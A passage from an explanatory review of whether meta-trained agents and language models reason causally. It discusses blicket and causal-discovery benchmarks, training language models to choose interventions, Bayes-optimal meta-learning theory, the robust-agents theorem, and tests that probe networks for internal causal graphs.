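The expert in these examples always tested colour, shape and texture in that order. In another version, the expert stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right feature, and Chinchilla did worse. The drop was largest when texture was the new feature, because the examples then never showed a test of texture or more than one failed experiment. Chinchilla therefore did best when it could copy a fixed routine. The game also has only three possible answers and no arrows between variables, so a lookup strategy is enough to make the final choice.

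Chinchilla is now far behind current models, which researchers test on harder problems, often without example episodes.

### Blicket tests with people and language models

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* describes a 2025 finding that language model agents did well on blicket machines that turn on with any one blicket (an OR rule) but failed on machines that need all of them (an AND rule). Adults have a similar bias.

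Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared six models with adults on machines with four objects, two of them blickets. Everyone could test any combination of objects and decide when to stop. They then had to name the blickets and the rule. The table shows how often they got both right:

| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
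| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The bias towards OR rules is clear in the weaker models but small in GPT-5, which beat the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the best human explorers on AND rules. But they defined the best humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

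A player could get every machine right without adapting to the results by testing each object alone and then each set of three, which takes eight tests. With an OR rule, the blickets are the objects that turn the machine on alone. With an AND rule, no object does, and the blickets are the objects whose absence keeps the machine off. GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in its successful AND trials, more than this fixed procedure needs, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence of adaptive experimentation.

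The choice of tests is better evidence. People and the stronger models mostly tested one or two objects at a time on OR machines but moved on to larger combinations on AND machines. Neither group was told the rule at the start, so this difference suggests that they were adjusting their tests to the results.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) looks at test choices more closely, using a version of the task with more kinds of rules. The model must state its current guess before each test, so the researchers can count how often it chooses tests that don't fit that guess.

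### Predicting well without finding the graph

Blicket machines have only a few possible rules. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a new random causal system for every episode, with three to seven variables presented as properties of a crystal. The agent reads earlier measurements, intervenes on one crystal and predicts the frequency of another that obeys the same equations. It must also report the arrows it infers in the causal graph. Unlike do(X = x), the interventions shift a property's base value without cutting the arrows into it.

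Yang and colleagues scored the agent's arrows with F1, which combines the share of those arrows that are correct with the share of the true arrows that the agent found. A perfect graph scores 1. With six variables and no interventions, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of episodes, but its F1 was 0.47. When it could both observe and intervene, its F1 rose to 0.80 and its accuracy in predicting the frequency fell to 80%.

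The agent can predict accurately even when its graph is poor because it can see all the other properties of the second crystal. It only needs a formula that fits the earlier measurements, which can work without separating causes from effects. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned the graph, as they were in the 2019 quiz.

GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 64% with seven variables. Agents left about half of their intervention budget unused in both successful and failed episodes, so a shortage of experiments was not the main cause of failure. In failed episodes, they often settled on a graph that contradicted their own data. Adding one step in which the agent checked its answer against the data raised accuracy with four variables from 48% to 60%.

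Language model agents did even worse in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), which asked them to recover whole graphs with a limited number of interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 0.32 and GPT-5.4 had 0.23, compared with 0.43 for a standard algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions. Random graphs scored 0.24, partly because the true graphs had many arrows. The paper presents these results as a check of the benchmark rather than a conclusion about language models.

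### Do agents run controlled experiments?

Newer models can do much better. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in November 2026 on random linear systems with no hidden variables. The agent has to find the direct causes of an outcome Y and estimate their effects. Every observation and experiment uses up part of a fixed budget. Individual cases respond differently to the same change, so the agent needs several measurements to separate an effect from chance.

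The main difficulty is separating direct causes from indirect ones. As in Bramley's tests with people, this takes controlled experiments, which change one variable while holding others fixed.

In the main comparison of six models, GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right direct causes in all 15 systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93% of them, and the two weakest models in 13% and 33%. Two of the six ran about ten controlled experiments per episode, and the other four ran at most one. Larger or more expensive models did not always do better. On a harder set, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 36%, though each was tested on only 11 systems, and the systems differed between the two models.

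Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find out where weaker agents go wrong. The model found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when given results from controlled experiments, but in only nine when the experiments left the other variables free. Even when shown the true graph and asked only for the size of each effect, it ran no controlled experiments itself. Its main weakness was therefore in designing experiments rather than interpreting the results of controlled ones.

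A budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, but it still rarely ran a controlled experiment. Adding a five-step procedure to the prompt took three models from no controlled experiments to between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode. With the procedure, their success rates were 87%, 73% and 40%, all below GPT-6 Astra's without it.

On larger graphs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly left more candidates unsettled. The average rose from 4.6 with 6 variables to 8.5 with 18. Among the candidates it did settle, it found a similar share of the true causes, 48% with 6 variables and 44% with 18.

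GPT-6 Astra's perfect score is strong evidence that a language model can investigate an unfamiliar causal system without training on that system. The score does not show that the model adapts its experiments to earlier results, because a fixed routine also works. Liu and colleagues wrote a statistical procedure that runs one controlled experiment for every candidate and then applies a standard test. It found the right causes in 299 of 300 trials under the same budget rule. After running all these experiments, an agent can identify each direct cause separately, without working out the rest of the graph.

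*Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes a case that comes closer to adaptive experimentation. A research agent trying to recover a causal graph still had a few errors to fix. It chose to intervene on two variables, and the results led it to the three arrow changes it needed. A single case can't show how often agents manage this.

### Training a language model to choose interventions

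Researchers can also train a language model specifically to choose experiments. Cooper and Velasquez did this in ACE with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In ACE, the causal graph is known and a separate learner only has to estimate the equations.

At each step, the language model reads the graph, the learner's current error for each variable and a summary of recent interventions. It writes four candidate interventions. The system tries each on a copy of the learner and scores it, mainly by how much it reduces the error. It then carries out the best candidate and uses direct preference optimisation to train the language model to prefer that candidate to the worst one.

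Cooper and Velasquez use comparisons because the size of the reward changes greatly during training. Early experiments teach the learner a lot, while later ones teach it about 500 times less. They model the reward for an intervention a at time t as

r_t(a) = f(t) g(a)

where f(t) shrinks as the learner improves and g(a) is how useful the intervention is compared with others. As long as f(t) stays positive, shrinking it leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. An ordinary reinforcement learning method has to estimate rewards whose scale keeps changing. With the same reward, one such method, PPO, ended with a median error of 2.06 on the five-node system.

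ACE made 99.8% of its interventions on the collider's two parents. Its median error on the collider was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a Bayesian method that chose the intervention with the highest expected information gain. Training the proposals was essential, because random proposals with the same scoring step gave an average error of 2.10. However, ACE tries all four candidates on the real system, and the reported budget includes only the one it then carries out.

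The 30-node result is less stable. ACE's lowest error during training averaged 1.95 over three runs, while the error with random interventions never fell below about 5.8. By the end of training, ACE's average error had risen to 4.13 (standard deviation 3.61), compared with 5.85 for random interventions.

Cooper and Velasquez trained and tested each policy on the same system, so ACE shows only that training can adapt a language model's experiments to one known graph. But CAASL chose useful interventions on systems it had not seen in training.

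### Reinforcement learning over many hidden systems

The closest equivalent of the 2019 study would train a language model by reward on many random causal graphs, let it choose interventions, and test it on new graphs. No published study appears to have done this. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models by reward on many graphs, but the models answered written questions and did not perform experiments.

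*TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) trained a model to investigate simulated advertising campaigns. In each episode, the simulator either makes a hidden change, such as raising a bid or taking a product out of stock, or changes nothing. The agent queries a database to find the cause and, where relevant, the affected group of users or adverts. The simulator has the correct answer, so it can reward the agent without human judges.

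On 235 held-out episodes, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave the full correct answer 16% of the time before training. Training on worked examples raised this to 64%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 76%. Claude Opus 5, without special training, reached 69%. The trained model also needed about half as many queries as before.

But TRACE's agent cannot intervene, and the 12 possible causes are the same in training and testing. Each cause has a typical pattern, such as higher costs and fewer clicks, so the model can store these patterns in its weights and only has to recognise them in new data. A test that left some causes out of training would show whether it had learned a more general way to investigate.

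*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did separate the training and test rules. Its agents draw paths through grid puzzles and have to discover which paths each puzzle allows. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning on 22 games and tested it on 17 games with new rules. Its score rose only from 2.1 to 5.4, on a scale where 100 roughly means solving the first five levels as efficiently as people. The untrained model scored 6.4 when it could reason at length before acting, which the researchers did not allow in the training comparison.

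The training also raised performance on four other discovery benchmarks by an average of 4.1 percentage points. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not improve. The training used only 22 games, so it was far less varied than that of the 2019 agents, which trained on tens of thousands of graphs.

Ning and colleagues also gave some models the hidden rules, as the Alchemy researchers had done with their agents. Claude Opus 5's score on a separate set of games rose from 59.9 to 97.8, so its main difficulty was finding the rules. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B's score rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it also struggled to use rules it already had. For such a model, training on new causal graphs might have to improve planning as well as experimentation.

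*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) comes closest to the 2019 training method. Its system, LaMer, trains a language model across several attempts at the same task, so early exploration can earn reward later. Between attempts, the model writes reflections and uses them to adapt without changing its weights. LaMer outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site, and it generalised better to harder and unfamiliar tasks. However, none of these tasks requires the agent to discover a causal graph.

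## Is this causal reasoning, or a close fit to the training tasks?

High scores on held-out graphs do not show how an agent gets its answers. The strategy that meta-training rewards most is a useful starting point because it depends only on the training distribution and the reward, not on the network.

### What the best possible agent does

Let θ stand for the hidden system in an episode, such as a causal graph with its weights, and let P(θ) be its frequency in training. By the time of the quiz, the agent has a history h, which contains its experiments and their results. It then takes an action a(h), which earns r(a(h), θ) on average in system θ. For a given way of experimenting, its average reward over training is

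Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_h P(h | θ) r(a(h), θ)

Bayes' rule gives P(θ) P(h | θ) = P(h) P(θ | h), so the same average can be written as

Σ_h P(h) [ Σ_θ P(θ | h) r(a(h), θ) ]

The agent sees h but not θ, so the best it can do is choose, for every history, the action with the highest value in the square brackets. That value is the expected reward under the posterior, P(θ | h), which is the probability of each system given the data the agent has seen. The prior is the training distribution. The same reasoning applies to choosing experiments, except that their value comes from the reward they make possible later.

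In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), five of whom also worked on the 2019 causal study, derive this result for agents with memory. They point out that nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network. Among all training episodes that begin with the same history, each system appears in proportion to its posterior probability, so a network that fits the average outcome of those episodes takes the evidence into account.

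They treat the agent's own past actions as interventions. If the agent set A to 5, that value is not evidence about the system, because the agent chose it without knowing θ. The probability of that choice is the same for every θ, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. Only the values of the other variables count as evidence.

### An example with two graphs

Suppose the only possible systems are A → B and B → A, with a weight of 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1 at both nodes. In the quiz, A is set to −5 and the agent has to predict B. B averages −5 if A causes B and 0 if B causes A, so the best prediction is −5 times the posterior probability of A → B.

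An ordinary sample with A = 0.1 and B = 0.2 favours A → B by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. An experiment is far more informative. If the agent sets A to 5 and B reads 4.9, the factor is e^1200. The table shows the best prediction for three training distributions:

| Share of A → B in training | Before any data | After the ordinary sample | After do(A = 5) gives B = 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.5 | −4.1 | −5 |
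| 10% | −0.5 | −1.7 | −5 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With weak evidence, the prediction depends heavily on the training distribution. After the experiment, the first two agents agree, although A → B was rare in one agent's training. The third agent cannot learn from the experiment because its prior rules out the true graph. Real networks can be less rigid, as Lampinen's agents were when they first encountered D influencing E.

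### An ideal agent may not need the graph

An agent can act on the posterior without storing it. Ortega and colleagues show that the agent's memory only has to hold a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to future choices. For a coin of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, and the order of the flips does not matter.

The same idea applies to the 2019 quiz. After the information phase, an agent only needs to know which other node to pick for each of the four visible nodes the quiz might set. This allows at most 3⁴ = 81 sets of answers. The six possible arrows between the visible nodes each have three possible weights, which makes 3⁶ = 729 graphs, so many graphs must share the same answers.

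In the worked episode, for example, the visible arrows are A → B (+1), B → C (−1), A → C (+1) and A → D (−1). The right choice is D when the quiz sets A, and C when it sets B. When it sets C or D, the other nodes all average zero. Deleting the arrow A → B changes none of these answers, so an agent could get every quiz right on both graphs without remembering whether that arrow exists.

The Bayesian account is therefore compatible with a lookup strategy. After one intervention on each node, such a strategy makes practically the same choices as an agent that knows the graph. Dasgupta and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that an agent can find the representation of causal structure best suited to the inferences it has to make. For this quiz, that representation may leave out much of the graph.

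Ortega's group consider the same problem from the designer's side, asking what training tasks must be like to give an agent a certain ability. They cite the 2019 causal study as an example of careful task design, but know of no formal language for answering the question in general.

### Do trained networks come close to the ideal?

The derivation describes the target of training, which a real network may not reach. Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training finds the best solution. The network also needs enough memory, and its behaviour on inputs that were not in training, or in episodes longer than those in training, depends on how well it generalises. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) includes tests of generalisation to longer sequences.

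Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the optimal behavior. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting coin tosses, and four were two-armed bandits. None of the tasks involved a causal graph. The researchers trained an LSTM ten times on each task, in episodes of 20 steps, and gave the network and the Bayes-optimal agent the same inputs.

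The two behaved almost identically. During training, separate networks also approached the ideal in similar ways, improving on different parts of the episode at different times.

Mikulik and colleagues then compared internal states. They trained a second network to translate the LSTM's state into that of the ideal agent, and the translated state led to the same outputs on nearly all tasks. Translation in the other direction often failed, probably because the LSTM keeps unnecessary detail. For example, it may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although both contain two heads and one tail.

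The comparison of states is also less convincing because, on the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks could often be matched to the ideal agent's about as well as those of trained networks. A large recurrent network with random weights ends up in a different state after almost every history, so a translator can recover a great deal from that state. The outputs are better evidence, since an untrained network does not act well.

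One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, thought that meta-learning was probably "just learning a better prior" and doubted that success on a two-armed bandit, after 100 million trials, is much evidence about harder problems. Another noted that the tests used the same kinds of task as training, and suspected that the unnecessary detail in the LSTM's states could make it behave differently on other kinds of task. A third wondered whether the translating network was powerful enough to produce the match by itself.

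The evidence that training on reward produces ideal performance on causal tasks is mixed. The interventional agents of 2019 came close to the best possible score, but the agents in Alchemy closed less than a tenth of the gap between a random heuristic and an ideal observer. Nobody has published the ideal score for the conditional agents. Calculating it, by weighing all 59,049 graphs against the four samples in each episode, would show how much of these agents' shortfall comes from the data and how much from the agents.

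### The case for judging by answers

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude in their main paper that their agents perform causal reasoning. They base this on the agents' behaviour, since the agents predict the effects of interventions on graphs they have not seen, and do so more accurately than correlations alone would allow. By this criterion, it does not matter how the agents arrive at their predictions.

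The best argument for calling this causal reasoning is that we also judge other minds by their behavior. The paper cites studies of babies, rats and birds in which researchers inferred causal reasoning from what the subjects did. Pearl's three levels also classify questions by the information needed to answer them, not by how someone works out the answers. If correct answers counted as causal reasoning only when they came from an internal graph, many people might not qualify either.

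Two procedures can agree on every question in one test and disagree on the next. For example, lookup and knowledge of the graph can give the same answers when one node is set in the quiz but different answers when two are. The mechanism therefore matters to anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do outside the test. A behavioural standard can meet this objection by requiring a wide enough range of questions, but the 2019 quiz contains only one kind.

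### Where the causal assumptions come from

Sceptics can argue that the causal knowledge came from the training distribution and that the agent merely fits it. Their strongest support is the causal hierarchy theorem (Bareinboim et al., 2022). As Richens and Everitt (2024) state it in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, even perfect answers to all observational questions are almost always insufficient to answer all interventional ones. The conditional agents saw only observational data within an episode, yet they beat the best possible score from correlation, so the missing information must have come from outside those data.

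Training gave the agents causal information in two ways. The graphs all had the same few possible weights and equal noise, and equal noise is enough to identify a fully observed linear graph. Even agents that learned each graph only from observations were trained on the results of interventions, because the quiz set one node to −5 and rewarded the agent with the value of another. If the reward had instead been the value a node has when the quiz node merely happens to be −5, the same network, with the same samples, would have been rewarded for the correlational answer.

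The reply is that every causal method needs assumptions. The theorem applies to statisticians as well as networks. The adjustment formula requires a graph, and Peters and Bühlmann's method requires equal noise variances or known ratios between them. If relying on such assumptions ruled out causal reasoning, nobody who works with observational data could be said to reason causally.

I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but there is still a difference in how the assumptions can be checked.

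A statistician writes down their assumptions, so a colleague can ask whether the noise really is equal. The agent's assumptions are spread over about 160,000 weights, and it has no way to report that they fail.

The objection also applies differently to interventional and conditional agents. A lookup strategy could explain the interventional agents' scores, although these agents need few assumptions about noise or weights because their experiments supply the causal information directly. Lookup cannot explain how conditional agents beat the correlational baseline, but their success depends on regularities in the training graphs.

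Pearl holds that networks trained only to predict cannot get beyond association. Butkus and Kriegeskorte accept his hierarchy of questions but reject this conclusion, because data that a network receives passively can still describe interventions. They quote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which Alice eats a cake to find out whether she will grow or shrink. A network that predicts such text is learning from reports of experiments.

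### Causal reasoning in degrees

In their workshop paper, Dasgupta and colleagues take the more moderate position that causal reasoning comes in degrees, and that the degree an agent reaches depends on its experience. Their agents all had the same architecture but learned different strategies depending on whether they received observations, conditional samples or interventions.

The researchers compare the agents' reasoning with that of people, whose causal inferences often err toward mere association and whose ideas of cause vary from one domain to another. If people learn causal reasoning from experience, differences in experience could explain this unevenness. The researchers contrast their approach with models in which a learner builds a theory of causality from ready-made logical parts. A neural network doesn't need these parts and can learn a method that falls between association and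 full causal inference.

The agents' scores alone do not establish that some agents reason more causally than others. Even a perfect reasoner would score lower with conditional samples than with interventions, because hidden confounders make some questions unanswerable from conditional samples. To show that one agent reasons less causally than another, the researchers would have to compare each agent's score with the best score possible from its own data. Two agents can also have the same average score when one answers some questions perfectly and the other answers all of them roughly.

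The position is easier to test if the degree means the range of questions and systems an agent can handle. By that measure, the 2019 agents show a narrow causal ability. They predict the effect of setting a single node in systems drawn from their training distribution. The published results do not establish how far the ability extends beyond such cases.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

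Richens and Everitt prove that making correct decisions in a wide enough range of situations requires a causal model. Their agent makes one decision in a system of causes and effects and receives a reward. Someone then changes the system by local interventions, which set or shift a variable without regard to the others, or by random mixtures of these, and the agent knows which change was made. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, an observer can use its decisions alone to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the reward.

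An invented example shows the idea behind the proof. X and Y are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns a point for guessing Y. Someone tells it that Y will be set to 1 with probability q, and that otherwise X will be set to 0. Let p be the probability that Y is 1 when X is set to 0. The agent should guess 1 once

q + (1 − q)p > 1/2

If the agent's guess switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. The observer repeats the procedure with X set to 1, and the guess switches at q = 0.167, which gives p = 0.4. The two values of p differ, so the observer can conclude, without seeing either variable, that X influences Y.

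The observer recovers an approximate model from an agent that is slightly worse than optimal, and weak arrows may be missing from it. The model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret (the reward lost compared with the best decisions) as long as the regret is small. Richens and Everitt measured how the errors grew by recovering models from simulated agents in 1,000 random systems, each with two hidden variables.

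The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To keep its reward high whatever changes, an agent must learn how the reward depends on its direct causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on up the graph.

The theorem concerns a single system, so it applies to a meta-trained agent only after the information phase, when the agent's weights and memory together fix how it will answer about the current graph. The interventional agents of 2019 meet some of the conditions at that point:

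| Condition | The 2019 quiz |
|---|---|
| The decision does not affect the variables behind the reward | Met: picking a node changes no values |
| The agent knows which change has occurred | Met: it receives a marker for the quiz node |
| Different systems call for different decisions | Met |
| The agent's regret is small | Nearly met, for the changes in the quiz |
| The agent copes with all local interventions on all variables, and with mixtures of them | Not met: the quiz only sets one visible node to −5 |
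| Each variable has a finite number of values | Not met, though the researchers assume this only for simplicity |

The theorem does not imply that these agents learned the graph, mainly because its condition about the range of changes is not met. With four possible changes, there are only 81 answers, too few for the agent's decisions to distinguish 729 graphs. The theorem does suggest an experiment, though. Researchers could save an agent's memory at the end of the information phase, run many different quizzes from that saved state, and see how much of the graph they can recover from its answers.

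Even a perfect score would not show how the agent reaches its answers. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that an observer can derive either from the other. An enormous table of decisions would also meet that description. Their theorem is the best support for judging an agent by its answers, since it shows how many answers are enough, but it does not show that a network computes with a graph. They add that rewarding an agent in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model but does not guarantee that it will learn one. The training data must also contain enough information to identify the model.

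*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) relaxes some conditions of the result by extending it to agents whose actions affect their environment. This is closer to Lampinen's task, where the agent's final choice is itself an intervention. But agents in that task still face far fewer kinds of change than the theorem requires.

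Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that an agent that can reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment. This conclusion is weaker because such a model can leave the causal relation between two variables undetermined, as they note in the preprint, *General agents contain world models* (2025). They suggest that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge, which fits the graded position. They also prove that an agent concerned only with immediate reward can be optimal without learning how its actions change the environment. The quiz is such a decision, but the experiments before it are not.

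*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what an agent must keep in memory to act well when it has to discover the structure for itself. This question is closer to the 2019 setting than a theorem about a fixed policy is. The count above partly answers it for the single-node quiz, since 81 memory states are enough at the end of the information phase.

### Tests that separate the procedures

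An agent could arrive at its answers by looking up earlier readings and reversing their signs, by relying on correlations, or by inferring the graph and calculating the effect of the quiz intervention. The table gives the prediction for each procedure in four tests. In the first three, which use the worked graph with its hidden root, the prediction is the node the agent would pick. In the last, which uses the single arrow A → B and conditional samples, it is the value the agent would expect for A.

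| Test | Lookup | Correlation | Inference of the graph | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz sets B, which the agent has set before | C | D | C | Run in 2019 |
| Quiz sets C, the only node the agent has never set | A guess | B | D | No separate scores published |
| Quiz sets A and B together | C or D | D | D | Not reported |
| Noise at B is half as large as in training, and the quiz sets B to −5 | −4 | −4 | −5 or 0 | Not reported |

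No single test separates all three procedures in every graph. When the quiz sets A and B together, correlation happens to give the right answer, and only lookup gives the wrong one. An agent that consistently picks C in the first test and D in the third across many graphs is probably doing more than correlation or lookup.

The test on a node that was never set is the easiest to run. D is the best pick there because, given the other readings, it could still average 5, while A and B will average 0. The 2019 agents with random interventions often faced such quizzes, so the researchers would only have had to score those episodes separately.

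If a test sets two nodes at once, the network might fail only because the input is unfamiliar, since it never received a marker for two nodes in training. A fairer test would train the network on some pairs of nodes and hold out others. Success on the held-out pairs would be strong evidence against lookup, but failure would be harder to interpret.

The noise test examines the assumptions an agent learned in training. With the original noise, a conditional sample in which B is 5 gives an average of 2.5 for A if A is the cause, and 5 if B is the cause. Halving the standard deviation of B's own noise raises the average from 2.5 to 4 when A is the cause. An agent that assumes the old noise will see that 4 is closer to 5 than to 2.5, conclude that B causes A, and expect A to be −5 in the quiz. An agent that relies on the weights can do better, because a weight of 1 from B to A would give an average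 of exactly 5, whatever the noise. It should conclude that A is the cause and expect A to be 0.

Lampinen and colleagues came closest to a full comparison when they checked their agents' choices against those of simpler strategies. But their agents learned by imitation, so the same comparison still needs to be made for agents trained by reward.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for the causal graph in a network's internal activity, usually with a probe, a small model trained to read a particular fact from that activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the fact. The probe may pick up something that correlates with the fact, and a powerful probe can succeed by exploiting noise.

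The danger is especially clear for the 2019 agents because their readings determine the visible arrows. A probe could work out the arrows from any memory that preserves the readings, even if the agent only looks up its answers. Mikulik's untrained networks show how easily this can happen. Researchers therefore also need to alter the agent's internal activity and check whether its answers change as the graph predicts. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) applies such causal tests to a transformer.

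Butkus and Kriegeskorte studied a network that had learned 59,049 linear causal models. They trained probes to read each causal model's weights from the network's layers, using most of the models for training and 1,000 others for testing. In the first layer, the probes did no better than chance, so the weights are not encoded in any simple form in the four-letter code that names a model. From about the fifth layer, the probes could read many of the weights. Altering the network's representation of one of these weights changed its counterfactual answers to match.

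This is the most direct evidence so far that a network both contains and uses a causal model, but the published example shows only one change to one model. The change was in the third layer, where the probe for that weight was right only 40% of the time, against 33% by chance. The result also concerns knowledge stored in the network's weights, not a graph worked out within an episode.

The nearest evidence on structure learned within an episode comes from a language model. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), the model reads a long sequence of words generated from a graph whose arrows show which words can follow each other, not what causes what. The researchers copied internal activity from a run on one graph into a run on another, and the predictions shifted towards the first graph. The shift extended to links that had never appeared in the second run's text, though for those links it came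 only in later layers. The result shows that the activity controls the predictions. It is weaker evidence that the model stores a graph and uses it to make predictions, because activity copied from a late layer may already contain a nearly finished prediction.

Richens and Everitt point to a similar experiment on the board game Othello. A network trained to predict legal moves developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, its predictions changed to match the new position, even for positions outside the training distribution.

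Two other studies recover causal graphs from trained networks. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) interprets a transformer's attention, the weights it uses to combine its inputs, as a linear causal model, and uses independence tests to recover the graph. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, use a trained network to find causal relations in a sequence of events, such as vehicle fault codes. Recovering a graph in this way shows that the network has learned relevant statistics, but it does not require the network itself to answer questions about interventions.

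No published study appears to have altered a causal graph inside an agent trained by reward on random graphs. A simple test would use a graph whose only visible arrows are A → B (+1) and B → C (−1). The right answer is C whether the quiz sets A or B to −5. Researchers would look for activity that encodes the arrow B → C and alter it to encode a weight of +1. An agent that calculates its answers from the graph should then stop choosing C in both quizzes. An agent that uses lookup stores the two answers separately, so changing what it remembers about B should not change its answer about A.
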